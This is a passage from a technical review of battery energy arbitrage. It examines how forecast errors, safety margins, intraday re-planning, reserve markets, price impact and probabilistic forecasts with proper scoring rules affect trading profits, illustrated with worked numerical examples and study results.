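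Total regret can still rise as profits shrink, because more trades come close to breaking even. In the Indian test by Mukherjee and Panda, doubling the wear cost cut the perfect-foresight profit of a four-hour battery from 66.7 to 50.6 lakh rupees per MW-year (a lakh is 100,000). Regret when using the average of three statistical forecasts rose from 2.43 to 3.14 lakh, or from 3.6% to 6.2% of the perfect-foresight profit. Low profits in Germany in 2020 similarly reduced capture ratios.

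### The optimizer's curse

A dispatch program compares many possible trades and picks those with the highest forecast profit. Some of these rank highly only because the forecast overstates their profit. The chosen trades therefore tend to earn less than predicted, even if the forecast errors average zero across all possible trades. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this the optimizer's curse.

The effect appears even in a choice between one trade and doing nothing. Suppose the true spread is 8 and trading costs 10, so the battery should stay idle. The forecast spread has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 5. The operator trades if the forecast spread is above 10, which happens when the error is above 2:

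P(error > 2) = 1 − Φ(2/5) ≈ 34%

The operator loses 2 on each of these trades, or about 0.69 per opportunity. When the operator trades, the forecast spread averages 13.3, so the program predicts an average profit of 3.3 per trade. The operator earns nothing when idle, so the other occasions do not offset these losses.

Having more trades to choose from makes the problem worse. If the program can choose among five such trades with independent errors, at least one will look profitable 88% of the time. With ten, at least one will look profitable 99% of the time. A day of 96 quarter-hours has 4,560 ways to buy in one period and sell in a later one. The effect is weaker than this count suggests because the errors are far from independent: many of the trades share a period, and forecast errors for neighbouring periods tend to move together. But random ups and downs in a forecast can still create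 apparent price differences that the program trades on.

The ideal forecast described earlier does not have this problem. It equals the expected price, so the profit it predicts for a schedule is the expected profit. In the example, the operator with a forecast spread of 13 should have allowed for the likelihood that such a high figure was partly error. The curse is therefore part of the reducible regret in Mukherjee and Panda's split, and a better-calibrated forecast can remove it.

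### How large a safety margin?

Matsumoto and Sasanuma (2026) proposed a simpler remedy for batteries, the guard bands used in the Matsumoto Lab simulator. With these, the operator trades only if the forecast spread exceeds the trading cost by some margin. Mukherjee and Panda summarise the findings as showing that forecast noise causes excessive trading and that guard bands reduce it.

The margins also block profitable trades. The next table extends the example with a margin of 5, so the operator trades only when the forecast spread is above 15 instead of 10. Average profits are per opportunity, including those the operator skips.

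| True spread | How often the operator trades, no margin | Average profit | How often, margin of 5 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34% | −0.69 | 8% | −0.16 |
| 12 | 66% | 1.31 | 27% | 0.55 |
| 20 | 98% | 9.77 | 84% | 8.41 |

The margin saves 0.53 when the true spread is 8 but costs 1.36 when it is 20. If these were the only two possible spreads, the margin would increase profit overall only if spreads of 8 were at least 2.6 times as common as spreads of 20.

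The best margin for average profit depends on what a typical trade is worth. Suppose the true spreads are normally distributed around an average μ with standard deviation τ, forecast errors have standard deviation σ, and trading costs C. The operator should then trade only if the forecast spread is above C by at least

margin = (C − μ) × σ² / τ²

With C at 10, μ at 4 and both standard deviations at 5, the margin is 6. If the average trade is instead worth 14, the margin is −4, and the operator should trade whenever the forecast spread is above 6, because a low forecast is then more likely to be an underestimate. Safety margins therefore make most sense when the average trade is unprofitable, as when spreads are thin or wear costs are high.

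Basing the margin on past errors can make it too large, because those errors include unpredictable price changes that even an ideal forecast would miss. Calculating it separately for the buying and selling prices can also make it too large, because errors in the same direction largely cancel in the spread. An operator who allows for a typical error of 10 in each price requires 20 of extra spread, when the typical error in the spread may be closer to 5. *Optimal Daily Trading of Battery Operations Using Arbitrage Spreads* (2021) avoids this by modelling the distribution of the spread between each pair of hours directly.

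### Safety margins and reserves in South Australia

Imannezhad and colleagues tested a similar safety margin on their twelve days. For each half-hour of the day, they averaged the worst 5% of forecast errors in each direction over the previous 28 days. They then lowered the forecast selling price and raised the forecast buying price by a fraction of those averages. The fraction rose with the volatility of past errors, up to 20%.

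They also tested the margin together with a reserve. The battery holds back 5% to 15% of its energy and releases it when actual prices indicate a shortage. If two of the last three five-minute prices were above 85% of the price cap, the operator sells the reserve and can also sell energy that the plan had set aside for later. The operator also sells reserve energy in the evening when the plan has the battery idle and recent prices are at least A$3,000.

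The table shows how much each method changed revenue compared with the unadjusted forecast, in Australian dollars. The study reports the reserve only for 1 February, 12 June and 2 July, so the last column repeats the margin's result for the other days.

| Day | Safety margin | Safety margin and reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | −504 | +100,884 |
| 12 February | −1,886 | −1,886 |
| 12 June | +20,688 | +35,463 |
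| 2 July | −84,892 | −55,510 |
| Eight other days | +2,091 | +2,091 |
| All twelve days | −64,502 | +81,042 |

The safety margin raised revenue on eight of the twelve days but reduced the total by 8%. Most of the loss came on 2 July, when the adjusted prices led the operator to fill the battery early and sell most of its energy before the final spike. Because the margin varies by half-hour, it changes the forecast's shape as well as the spread required for a trade. It can lower the forecast selling price most at times of day when forecasts have recently overstated spikes, and a real spike may come at one of those times.

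The margins are also based on very little data, since the worst 5% of 28 errors covers only one or two days. This may be why narrowing the range to the worst 2.5% left revenue unchanged on both days tested. On 2 July, widening it to the worst 10% recovered about A$8,200 of the loss.

With the reserve, total revenue was about 10% higher than with the unadjusted forecast, and the capture ratio rose from 55% to 61%. Without 1 February, however, the combined method would have earned about A$20,000 less than the unadjusted forecast. That day's gain came from reacting to actual prices, not from the safety margin. The plan based on the unadjusted forecast was not allowed to react to actual prices. The same reserve rules might have helped that plan just as much, but the study did not test this.

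Holding back too much energy also reduces earnings. On 2 July, the battery earned A$102,487 with a 5% reserve, A$122,678 with 10% and A$101,766 with 15%. The largest reserve left too little energy for the planned trades. The totals above use the 10% result for that day, although an operator could not have known beforehand that 10% would earn the most.

### Learning when not to trade

An operator can also learn from data when not to trade, instead of setting a margin in advance. *When and How Should a Power Trader Engage in Arbitrage?* (Heiser, Kazempour and Pourahmadi, 2026) does this for a wind farm that trades between two markets. The wind farm sells its expected output in the day-ahead auction. Any difference between the amounts sold and generated is settled later at the balancing price, which depends on whether the grid has too little power or too much.

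If the day-ahead price is 60 euros and the balancing price is 40, selling an extra MWh that the wind farm won't produce earns 20 euros. If the balancing price turns out to be 500, the same sale loses 440. The trader can avoid this risk by bidding exactly the production forecast.

Heiser and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the probability that the day-ahead price will be the higher of the two. The trader speculates only if the classifier is confident enough, with a separate threshold for each direction, and otherwise bids the production forecast. A second model decides how far to depart from that forecast. The researchers choose the thresholds based on profit, or on the average of the worst outcomes, rather than on the share of correct predictions.

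The share of correct predictions would be a poor guide to profit, as data from western Denmark show. After a change in the balancing system in March 2025, the day-ahead price was usually higher than the balancing price, with a median difference of 16.7 euros per MWh. But the mean difference was −3.3 euros, because the balancing price occasionally rose very high. A trader who always sold extra power day-ahead would have been right most of the time but lost money overall.

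For a wind farm combined with an electrolyser, which uses electricity to make hydrogen, the method raised mean profit in western Denmark by about 7% compared with never speculating. The 7% includes gains from choosing the direction and size of each trade, so it doesn't show how much abstaining alone added. The method's gains were largest when market conditions changed little between the training and test periods.

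The same idea could apply to a battery, but the battery's safe option is harder to value. A wind farm that abstains still sells its expected output at the day-ahead price, while a battery that does so keeps its charge, whose value depends on later prices that the operator must also forecast.

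## Continuous trading and several markets at once

A day-ahead auction gives a battery operator one chance to use a forecast. In continuous intraday trading, the operator can trade the same delivery period repeatedly until shortly before delivery, so a mistake may cost little if the operator reverses it in time. Many operators also sell in several markets, where a forecast error in one can affect their earnings in the next.

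### Re-planning as prices change

The usual method is the rolling intrinsic strategy. *Rolling intrinsic for battery valuation in day-ahead and intraday markets* (Oeltz and Pfingsten, 2025) applies it to German trading. At each step, the operator looks up the current prices for all remaining delivery periods. It can buy immediately at the ask price or sell immediately at the lower bid price. An optimisation program finds the best schedule at those prices, counting only the cost or income from changing the positions the operator already holds. The operator makes the trades needed to reach that schedule and repeats the calculation an hour, a minute or a fraction of a second later. When delivery of a period starts, its trades become final, and the program continues from the battery's new charge.

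Until delivery, a position is only a contract, so the operator can cancel it with the opposite trade. In the earlier four-hour example, Forecast B led the operator to buy hour 1 and sell hour 3 instead of buying hour 2 and selling hour 4. If intraday prices equal the auction prices, the operator can sell hour 1 back at 40 and buy hour 2 at 30, then buy hour 3 back at 60 and sell hour 4 at 90. These corrections bring in 10 and 30 euros, so the profit rises from 20 to 60 and the regret falls to zero. In practice, the operator buys at the ask and sells at the lower bid, so every correction costs something and some are not worth making.

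The strategy uses only current prices and needs no forecast. It trades only when the change is immediately profitable, so each revision adds to the profit already secured. Its weakness is that it takes an immediate profit even when waiting could earn more, as an example adapted from Hirsch and colleagues shows. A lossless one-hour battery of 1 MWh starts and ends empty, and the operator can trade in two rounds.

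| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, bid / ask | 28 / 30 | 25 / 27 | 58 / 60 | 63 / 65 |
| Second round, bid / ask | 31 / 32 | 29 / 32 | 66 / 68 | 64 / 65 |

The rolling strategy buys hour 2 at 27 and sells hour 4 at 63, which secures 36 euros. In the second round it buys back hour 4 at 65 and sells hour 3 at 66, for a total of 37. An operator who expects the price of hour 3 to rise buys hour 2 at 27, waits, and sells hour 3 at 66, earning 39. But this operator holds a purchase without a matching sale between the rounds, and would have earned only 28 if the bids for hours 3 and 4 had fallen to 50 and 55.

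### Crude forecasts and fast trading

*The Value of Battery Energy Storage in the Continuous Intraday Market* (Hornek, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests how much a battery earns with a very simple forecast when its operator re-plans every five minutes. For each quarter-hour up to five hours ahead, the forecast is the average price of the last four trades. For later periods, it is the price from the previous afternoon's intraday auction. The simulated trades clear at the average price over the following minute. With German data for 2023, a one-hour battery of 1 MW earned 146,237 euros, against 164,400 with perfect foresight, a capture ratio of 89%. For a five-hour battery, the ratio was 93%.

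The benchmark is probably lower than the profit from true perfect foresight. The program uses a single price per period each time it plans, so perfect foresight here appears to mean knowing the prices of the next trades, not how prices will move until delivery. The simulation leaves out wear costs, trading fees and cycle limits, and the one-hour battery completes about seven cycles a day. If each cycle cost 23.26 euros, as in the German day-ahead test of 192 forecasts, the same schedules would earn about 85,000 euros and the capture ratio would fall to 82%.

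The same battery would have made only 40,590 euros in the day-ahead auction, even with perfect foresight. Much of the difference comes from quarter-hourly prices, which this auction lacked in 2023. In the quarter-hourly intraday auction alone, the battery would have made 109,590 euros with perfect foresight.

*Daily Episodic and Continuous Arbitrage Trading with Electric Batteries* (Hou and Bunn, 2024) found the opposite ranking in British data from 2019 to 2021, with continuous trading earning only 28% as much as day-ahead trading. Continuous trading captured less than 30% of its own perfect-foresight profit, compared with more than 60% for day-ahead trading. But the continuous trader in this study settles each hour once, close to delivery, using a plan for the next 24 hours. When it buys, it has no sale agreed, so it depends on a forecast of later prices. The rolling strategy agrees the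 purchase and the sale at the same time and can revise both, so the two results are for quite different ways of trading.

How often the operator re-plans also affects profit. *High-frequency intraday trading for battery storages* (Schaurecker, Wozabal and colleagues, 2025) replayed every order for hourly periods in the German market in 2021. A battery of 10 MW and 10 MWh earned 221,000 euros when the operator re-planned once an hour. It earned 349,000 euros when the operator re-planned after every relevant change in the available orders, 58% more than with hourly re-planning and 14% more than with re-planning once a minute. Re-planning every 15 minutes earned only about as much as a fixed schedule based on the day-ahead prices.

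The fast version allowed 200 milliseconds for communication and other delays, plus computing time. About 7% of its orders failed because the matching offer had gone by the time they arrived. The program usually corrected the resulting imbalance in less than a second, but the failures still cost an estimated 6% to 7% of profit. Schaurecker and colleagues also made the strategy trade less readily by penalising trades in periods with a wide gap between bid and ask. This raised profit by 8.4% in months not used to set the penalty. Trading faster therefore raised profit more than this simple penalty did, but some of the gain from speed comes from taking good offers before other traders do, so not every battery could achieve the full gain.

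### Kendall's tau and the search for a threshold

If the operator can correct so much later, perhaps a forecast needs only to be good enough. Falezza tried to find the point at which further accuracy stops paying, using Kendall's tau. For a day with n periods,

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Forecast B orders four of the day's six pairs of hours correctly and two wrongly, so its tau is 2/6, or 0.33. A day of 96 quarter-hours has 4,560 pairs. A tau of 0.85 means 342 of them are in the wrong order, and a tau of 0.95 means 114 are.

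Falezza ran 24,000 simulations of a 10 MW, 10 MWh battery that re-plans its intraday trades every 15 minutes. The forecasts were actual prices mixed with random noise in proportions that produced a chosen tau. Until tau reached about 0.70, each increase of 0.15 raised the capture ratio by roughly 22 percentage points. The ratio levelled off at a tau between 0.85 and 0.95, and above this range the battery captured at least 97% of perfect-foresight profit. The plateau began in the same range in the crisis years of 2022 and 2023 as in the calmer years.

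He then tested five benchmark forecasts on German prices from 2023 to 2025.

| Forecast | How it works | MAE (euros) | Tau | Capture ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | Uses the actual prices | 0.00 | 1.000 | 100.0% |
| Hybrid | Machine learning for the next eight hours, day-ahead prices after that | 1.30 | 0.948 | 99.7% |
| Day-ahead | Uses the hour's day-ahead price for each quarter-hour | 2.22 | 0.928 | 99.5% |
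| Machine learning | Predicts one step at a time from past prices, weather and the calendar | 2.75 | 0.918 | 99.2% |
| Persistence | Repeats the previous day's prices | 30.10 | 0.000 | 32.8% |

The hybrid's MAE is 53% lower than that of the machine-learning forecast, but its capture ratio is only half a percentage point higher. Falezza values the gain at less than 9 euros a day and concludes that operators whose forecasts pass the threshold should stop paying for more accuracy.

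The results support diminishing returns better than they support tau as the right measure. MAE ranks all five benchmarks in the same order as profit, and Falezza's index of disagreement between the two rankings is zero. In the simulations, each artificial forecast is α × actual price + (1 − α) × noise, so its error is (1 − α) × (actual price − noise). Raising α therefore both increases tau and reduces MAE, and the rise in profit could be due to either.

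The threshold also depends on how the artificial forecasts are made. Mixing in noise this way narrows the forecast spreads, so the battery trades more cautiously and loses less when prices are put in the wrong order. With two other methods that keep the full range of actual prices, one of them by shuffling prices between periods, the threshold rose to between 0.95 and 0.99. Yet the three realistic forecasts with high capture ratios all captured more than 99% with a tau below 0.95. The benchmarks give no evidence of where the plateau begins, because none has a tau between 0 and 0.918. Even a perfect order does not guarantee the best schedule, as the earlier examples with losses and wear costs showed.

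Some of the benchmark figures are hard to reconcile with other evidence. An MAE of 2.22 euros implies that intraday prices in Falezza's data stayed very close to the day-ahead prices. In the German backtest for May 2024 described earlier, a commercial forecast of the intraday auction had an MAE of 14.94. The persistence forecast's tau of exactly zero is also odd, because German prices have a regular daily pattern. It is odd too that this forecast captures a third of the profit with no information about the order of prices. The intraday prices in this test may have been much easier to predict than those a real trader faces.

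### Dividing the battery between energy and reserves

Batteries can also earn money by standing ready to correct the grid's frequency. In Germany, the main products are frequency containment reserve (FCR), which responds within seconds, and automatic frequency restoration reserve (aFRR), which takes over more slowly. Grid operators pay for the promised power in advance, so a battery operator has to decide how much of the battery to commit before trading the rest.

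A reserve commitment ties up energy as well as power. Falezza's model holds back 0.5 MWh for each MW of FCR and 1 MWh for each MW of aFRR. A weekly program that planned for 30 price scenarios put 5 of the battery's 10 MW into FCR in all 157 weeks, which was the most the energy requirement allowed. On average, about 4.4 MW remained for intraday trading, and the battery completed 0.86 intraday cycles a day. The table shows average revenue from 2023 to 2025.

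| Strategy | Revenue (euros per day) |
|---|---|
| Simple day-ahead rule: charge in the six cheapest hours, discharge in the six dearest | 492 |
| Reserves only | 1,131 |
| Intraday trading only | 1,432 |
| Reserves and energy, fixed bidding rule | 1,696 |
| Reserves and energy, bids adapted to market conditions | 1,753 |
| Reserves and energy, perfect foresight in all markets | 2,573 |

Adding reserves to intraday trading raised revenue by 264 euros a day, and adapting the reserve bids added another 57 euros. Replacing the machine-learning forecast with perfect intraday foresight would raise the capture ratio by 0.8 percentage points, worth about 11 euros a day to a battery that trades only intraday. In this model, dividing the battery well between markets adds far more revenue than improving the intraday forecast.

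The model probably understates what intraday trading can earn, though. Falezza calculates that FCR earned 6.5 times as much per MW as intraday trading, but he attributes this to reserve commitments leaving little energy to trade. With better trading, he expects a ratio of two to four. His full system earned about 64,000 euros per MW-year, while the one-hour battery of Hornek and colleagues earned 146,237 from intraday trading alone, or about 85,000 after the wear cost assumed above. The years and cost assumptions differ, but committing half of a battery to reserves may not be the best choice in every case.

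Dividing a battery's capacity well between markets also takes good forecasts. Ebrahimi and colleagues showed this in their Swedish simulation, where the day-ahead energy price forecast affected profit more than any reserve price forecast did.

In Switzerland, reservoir levels may be the most useful information for this decision. Falezza found that downward reserve, which absorbs surplus power, earned an average of 20,022 euros per MW in weeks when reservoirs were unusually full for the season and 2,480 in weeks when they were unusually low. Reservoir levels were most strongly linked to reserve prices two to four weeks later, so operators can see the change in levels before prices respond. But reservoir levels explained only about 4% of the variation in weekly revenue.

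### When the forecast sets the price of an order

In Falezza's simulation, the forecast determines only when the battery trades, and every trade goes through at the actual price. Hirsch and colleagues also use the forecast to set order prices. For each delivery hour, their model predicts the range of prices until trading closes. The operator places buy orders near the bottom of the range and sell orders near the top for other traders to accept, but takes any attractive offer that is already available.

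Using forecasts this way raised profits in 2023 and 2024 by 1% to 27% for two-hour batteries and by 13% to 42% for four-hour batteries, compared with the rolling strategy without forecasts. The gains were largest for the biggest batteries, which benefit most from waiting until more orders are available. One-hour batteries earned less with forecasts. As in the day-ahead auction, a short duration leaves a battery more exposed to a single bad forecast.

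The trading strategy behind these results turns off forecast-based orders when their predicted profit looks implausibly large. It also reduces these orders during the last two hours before delivery and stops them 40 minutes before delivery. Without such limits, an operator might wait too long for a price that never occurs and have to close the position at a bad price.

The link between larger errors and lower daily profits, mentioned earlier, comes from further tests without the safeguard. Forecasts that changed a lot from one update to the next were also associated with lower profits. Wider prediction intervals led to fewer executed orders because they put the orders further from current prices, but the executed orders earned more. If an operator asks 70 euros in the right hour but the price peaks at 68, the order fails even though the forecast ranked every hour correctly. With a forecast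 3 euros lower, the operator would have sold the energy.

The day-ahead studies found weak correlations using total profits over a long period, while Hirsch and colleagues compare daily profits. Volatile days tend to bring both larger errors and wider spreads, which should make a negative link between error and profit harder to find. They still found one, which suggests that accuracy has value for this kind of trading.

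### How a real forecast can beat a perfect one

*Optimized Operation of Standalone Battery Energy Storage Systems* simulated a 10 MW, 10 MWh battery that trades first in the day-ahead auction, then in the intraday auction and finally in continuous trading. The table shows revenue for about a month from May 2024, in thousands of euros.

| Forecasts | Day-ahead auction | Intraday auction | Continuous trading | Total |
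|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect in all three markets | 41.4 | 22.4 | 67.7 | 131.5 |
| Real for the day-ahead auction | 38.4 | 24.5 | 69.2 | 132.1 |
| Real for both auctions | 38.4 | 16.1 | 72.0 | 126.5 |

The real day-ahead forecast lost 3,000 euros in the first auction, but the battery earned 3,600 more in the two later markets. This is possible because the program optimises one market at a time. With only two markets, let q₁ be the schedule the operator commits to at the first market's prices, p₁, and q₂ the final schedule after trading at the second market's prices, p₂. Without trading costs, and with one-hour periods,

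profit = Σₜ p₁q₁ + Σₜ p₂(q₂ − q₁) = Σₜ p₂q₂ + Σₜ (p₁ − p₂)q₁

Whatever the starting position, the operator can reach the final schedule that is best at the second market's prices. The first schedule therefore affects profit only through the last term, which depends on the price difference between the markets. A program that covers only the first market maximises Σₜ p₁q₁ instead, so even with a perfect forecast of p₁ it can produce the wrong schedule for the two markets together.

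Suppose day-ahead prices for four hours are again 40, 30, 60 and 90 euros. With a perfect day-ahead forecast, one operator buys hour 2 at 30 and sells hour 4 at 90, for a profit of 60. Another operator has a poor forecast and sells hour 3 at 60 instead, for a profit of 30. Intraday, hour 3 then falls to 50 and hour 4 rises to 95, while the other prices stay the same. The first operator can't increase its profit by trading again. The second buys back hour 3 at 50 and sells hour 4 at 95, which adds 45 and brings its total profit to 75. It did better by luck, because it had sold the hour whose price later fell.

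A difference of 600 euros, less than half a percent of revenue in a single month, is no reason to prefer a forecast with errors. When the intraday auction prices were also forecast rather than known, revenue from that auction fell by 8,400 euros and continuous trading recovered only 2,800. The simulation also understates the cost of corrections, because it lets the battery trade any volume at the average price of the last trading hour, with no bid-ask spread. A capture ratio above 100% means that the benchmark is not a true upper limit. Optimising all three markets together with known prices would give one.

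### Batteries large enough to move prices

All these results become less favourable as the battery grows, because larger orders get worse prices. In an example from Schaurecker and colleagues, sellers offer 22 MWh at 37 euros per MWh and 12 MWh at 45. An operator who buys 30 MWh takes all of the first offer and 8 MWh of the second, and pays an average of 39.13 euros per MWh. Their simulation includes this effect for every trade. For one-hour batteries, yearly profit per MWh of capacity fell with battery size as follows.

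| Capacity (MWh) | Profit (euros per MWh of capacity) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 36,600 |
| 10 | 34,900 |
| 20 | 32,600 |
| 40 | 29,700 |

Doubling a 20 MWh battery adds only about 26,800 euros in profit for each extra MWh, because the larger trades also worsen the prices for the original capacity. Between 5 and 40 MWh, profit per MWh fell by 19% for one-hour batteries but by only 12% for two-hour batteries, which trade half as much power for the same capacity. The day-ahead auction can absorb larger trades. Oeltz and Pfingsten put its German volume on EPEX SPOT in 2024 at 291 terawatt-hours, compared with 91 in continuous trading.

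Price impact also changes which forecast errors matter. Suppose the spread is S before the operator trades, and each MWh traded narrows it by m. Trading V MWh then earns V(S − mV), which is highest when V = S/(2m). If the forecast spread is wrong by e, the operator trades the wrong volume and

regret = e² / (4m)

If a spread of 60 euros per MWh narrows by 0.50 euros for each MWh traded, the best volume is 60 MWh and the profit is 1,800 euros. A forecast error of 10 euros in the spread costs 50 euros, and an error of 20 euros costs 200. Unless the battery's own limits fix the volume, every error in the spread forecast changes how much a battery this large trades, and regret grows with the square of the error.

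Errors that many operators share can do far more harm. Suppose ten operators trade the same 60-euro spread, and each allows for the volume the other nine will trade. With a correct forecast, each trades about 11 MWh and earns about 60 euros. If all ten use a forecast of 66 euros, each trades 12 MWh, and the combined 120 MWh closes the spread, so nobody earns anything. A single large operator with the same error would lose only 1% of its profit. If the ten had different forecasts, their errors would partly cancel in the total volume. If they shared a forecast that was too low, they would all trade less and their profits would rise. With a forecast of 54 euros, each would earn about 107 euros.

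Real markets show signs of this kind of collective response. In the British data, the average spread between two hours of the same day was £10.63 in the day-ahead auction and £8.41 in intraday trading. Hou and Bunn suggest that power plant operators respond to published forecasts of spare capacity by offering less when a surplus is likely and more when supply looks tight. On the days they show, when spare capacity was forecast to exceed 1,500 MW eight hours ahead, it shrank towards 1,000 MW by delivery, and when it was forecast to be near zero, it grew. The recent fall in Australian spreads shows a similar effect over a longer period.

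Backtests leave out how other traders would respond to the battery's orders. Schaurecker and colleagues remove from the historical record the orders their battery has taken, but they leave the other traders' behavior unchanged. The backtest by Hirsch and colleagues has the same limitation. The profits in both studies are therefore estimates for one additional battery, and a fleet using the same program and forecasts would probably earn less per MWh.

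## Forecasts of the whole price distribution and trading under risk

Most of the forecasts described so far give one price for each period. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution of possible prices, so it can show that 50 euros is likely but 300 is possible. Whether this extra information is worth anything depends on the kind of order the operator places and how much risk the operator will accept.

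### When a distribution helps

In *Bidding and Scheduling in Energy Markets*, Beykirch, Janke and Steinke (2022) worked out the simplest forecast that still allows the best possible decision in a range of situations. An operator who commits a battery to a fixed schedule and cares only about average profit needs just the expected price in each period.

An order with a price limit is different because the amount traded depends on the price. The table lists the price forecast each decision requires if prices are the only uncertainty.

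| Equipment | Fixed schedule | Orders with price limits |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant without start-up costs | Expected prices | None |
| Power plant with start-up costs | Expected prices | Joint distribution for each pair of neighbouring periods |
| Storage | Expected prices | Joint distribution for all periods |

A joint distribution describes how uncertain each period's price is and how prices in different periods move together. A power plant without start-up costs needs no forecast because it can offer its power at its fuel cost and will then run exactly when that is profitable. A battery has no equivalent of a set fuel cost, because the most it should pay for power in one hour depends on the price it can get in another.

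Suppose a lossless 1 MWh battery buys in one hour, at a price equally likely to be 30 or 70 euros, and, if it has bought, sells in a later hour, at a price equally likely to be 50 or 90. If the two prices are always high together or low together, the spread is always 20. If one is high whenever the other is low, the spread is either 60 or −20. An operator who buys at any price earns 20 euros on average in both cases. A buying limit of 50 euros lowers the average to 10 in the first case, because it rules out half of the profitable trades. In the second case it raises the average to 30, because it rules out only the losing trades. Separate forecasts for the two hours would be identical in both cases, so the operator could not use them to decide whether to set the limit.

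The gain from a joint forecast can still be small. When Beykirch and colleagues simulated a power plant with start-up costs, joint forecasts clearly beat separate ones only if prices in the two periods were very strongly correlated.

Risk is the other reason to forecast a distribution. An operator with loan payments to meet may accept a lower average profit in return for fewer bad days. A common measure of this risk is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average result across the worst outcomes, for instance the worst 10%. The value-at-risk is the threshold that separates those outcomes from the rest.

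Suppose one trade has an expected spread of 50 euros and another 40. All four prices are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The prices in the first trade are uncorrelated, while those in the second have a correlation of 0.9, so its spread varies much less. In the worst 10% of cases, the first trade earns about 25 euros on average and the second about 32. An operator who cares only about average profit takes the first trade, and one who maximises the average over those worst cases (the CVaR) takes the second. If the forecast ignored the correlation, the second trade would appear to earn only about 15 euros in its worst cases, and the cautious operator would choose the riskier first trade.

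### Scoring a distribution

A quantile is the level that the actual price has a given chance of falling below. If the price is normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, its 10% quantile is 37.2 and its 90% quantile is 62.8. The range between them is an 80% prediction interval. Many probabilistic forecasts consist of 99 quantiles for each hour, from 1% to 99%.

A scoring rule turns a forecast distribution and the actual outcome into a number, with lower numbers for better forecasts. It is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score. In symbols, let S(F, G) be the expected score of forecast F when the true distribution is G. Then a proper rule satisfies

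S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for every F

and a strictly proper rule allows equality only when F = G.

Some scoring rules look reasonable but are not proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that a price spike has a 10% chance. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a spike, 0 for none), the expected penalty is 0.18 for reporting 10% and 0.10 for reporting zero, so the forecaster does best by reporting zero. If the penalty is the squared difference, the expected penalty is 0.09 for reporting 10% and 0.10 for reporting zero, so the forecaster does better by reporting the true belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the squared rule to Brier, who in 1950 was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

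The usual strictly proper rule for a single price is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution and y is the actual price,

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second rewards forecasts for expressing uncertainty, and without it forecasters would score best by reporting a single price. *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (2025) notes that when the forecast is a single price, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. The CRPS can therefore be used to compare probabilistic forecasts with single-price forecasts.

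The energy score extends the CRPS to a whole day. X, X′ and y become lists of 24 prices, and the distance between two lists is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The score is strictly proper for the joint distribution, so in principle it detects errors in how prices in different hours move together, which the CRPS can't do when calculated hour by hour.

### Orders with limits set by quantiles

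Researchers also judge probabilistic forecasts by the money a simulated battery earns with them. The most popular method comes from Uniejewski (2023), in *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging*. The battery holds 2.5 MWh, of which it never uses the last 0.5, and starts the day with enough energy to either charge or discharge 1 MWh. Each day the operator takes three steps:

1. Use the median forecast to choose the cheapest hour for buying and the dearest for selling.
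2. Choose a prediction interval, such as 80%. Set the buying limit at the top of the interval in the cheap hour, which is the 90% quantile, and the selling limit at the bottom of the interval in the dear hour, which is the 10% quantile.
3. Trade at the auction price in each hour where the price meets the limit.

If only one order goes through, the battery ends the day too full or too empty. The next day, the operator adds an order without a price limit to correct this.

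Uniejewski tested the method on German and Spanish day-ahead prices from mid-2017 to the end of 2023. In Spain, trading on the best forecast with a 94% interval earned up to 3.5% more profit per MWh traded than placing orders without price limits. Price limits can raise profit per MWh by making the battery trade less, so this result doesn't show that the operator earned more in total.

Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices*, list seven studies that use this strategy or a close variant. One of them, *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models* (2025), describes it as a way to judge forecasting methods. For the strategy to work that way, better forecasts should earn more.

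### How a dishonest forecast can win

Hirsch and Ziel prove that it may not. They simplify the strategy by pairing the two orders, so that both go through or neither does. If Q_b is the buying limit and Q_s the selling limit, then without energy losses

expected profit = P(both orders go through) × E[selling price − buying price | both go through]

A forecaster who exaggerates the uncertainty raises the buying limit and lowers the selling limit, so more pairs of buy and sell orders go through, but the average profit per pair falls. If the forecaster understates the uncertainty, fewer pairs go through and the average profit per pair rises. Total profit is the number of pairs multiplied by the average profit per pair, and it is not necessarily highest when the forecast matches the true distribution.

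Suppose the prices are independent and normally distributed, with means of 50 and 100 euros and a standard deviation of 10. With the true distribution, the limits are 62.8 for buying and 87.2 for selling. Each order has a 90% chance of going through, so both go through 81% of the time. The average spread when they do is 53.9 euros, so the expected profit is 0.81 × 53.9, or about 43.7 euros. If the forecaster states a standard deviation of 15, the limits become 69.2 and 80.8. Both orders then go through about 95% of the time, the average spread falls to 51.3, and the expected profit rises to 48.5.

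The table adds two other false forecasts and a second case in which the price spread is smaller and less certain, with means of 90 and 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The CRPS is the expected score for one hour in the first case.

| Stated standard deviation | Pairs that go through | Profit, means 50 and 100 | Profit, means 90 and 100 | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true value | 55% | 32.1 | 15.1 | 6.10 |
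| True value | 81% | 43.7 | 14.4 | 5.64 |
| 1.5 times the true value | 95% | 48.5 | 11.9 | 5.92 |
| 3 times the true value | over 99.9% | 50.0 | 10.0 | 8.31 |

With the wide spread, profit rises as the forecast gets worse, until the limits are so loose they hardly matter. With the thin spread, the overconfident forecast yields the most profit. The true distribution has the best expected CRPS, because the score is strictly proper.

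The strategy goes wrong because it bases the buying limit on how unusual a price would be instead of what the energy is worth. In the first case, the operator refuses to buy at 65 euros because such a price is unlikely, although the energy will probably sell for about 100. The best buying limit is the expected selling price, given that the sale goes through. This is about 100 euros in the first case, five standard deviations above the mean buying price, and about 107 in the second, roughly the 80% quantile. No fixed quantile suits both cases, so a false forecast can earn more by moving the limit closer to the best one.

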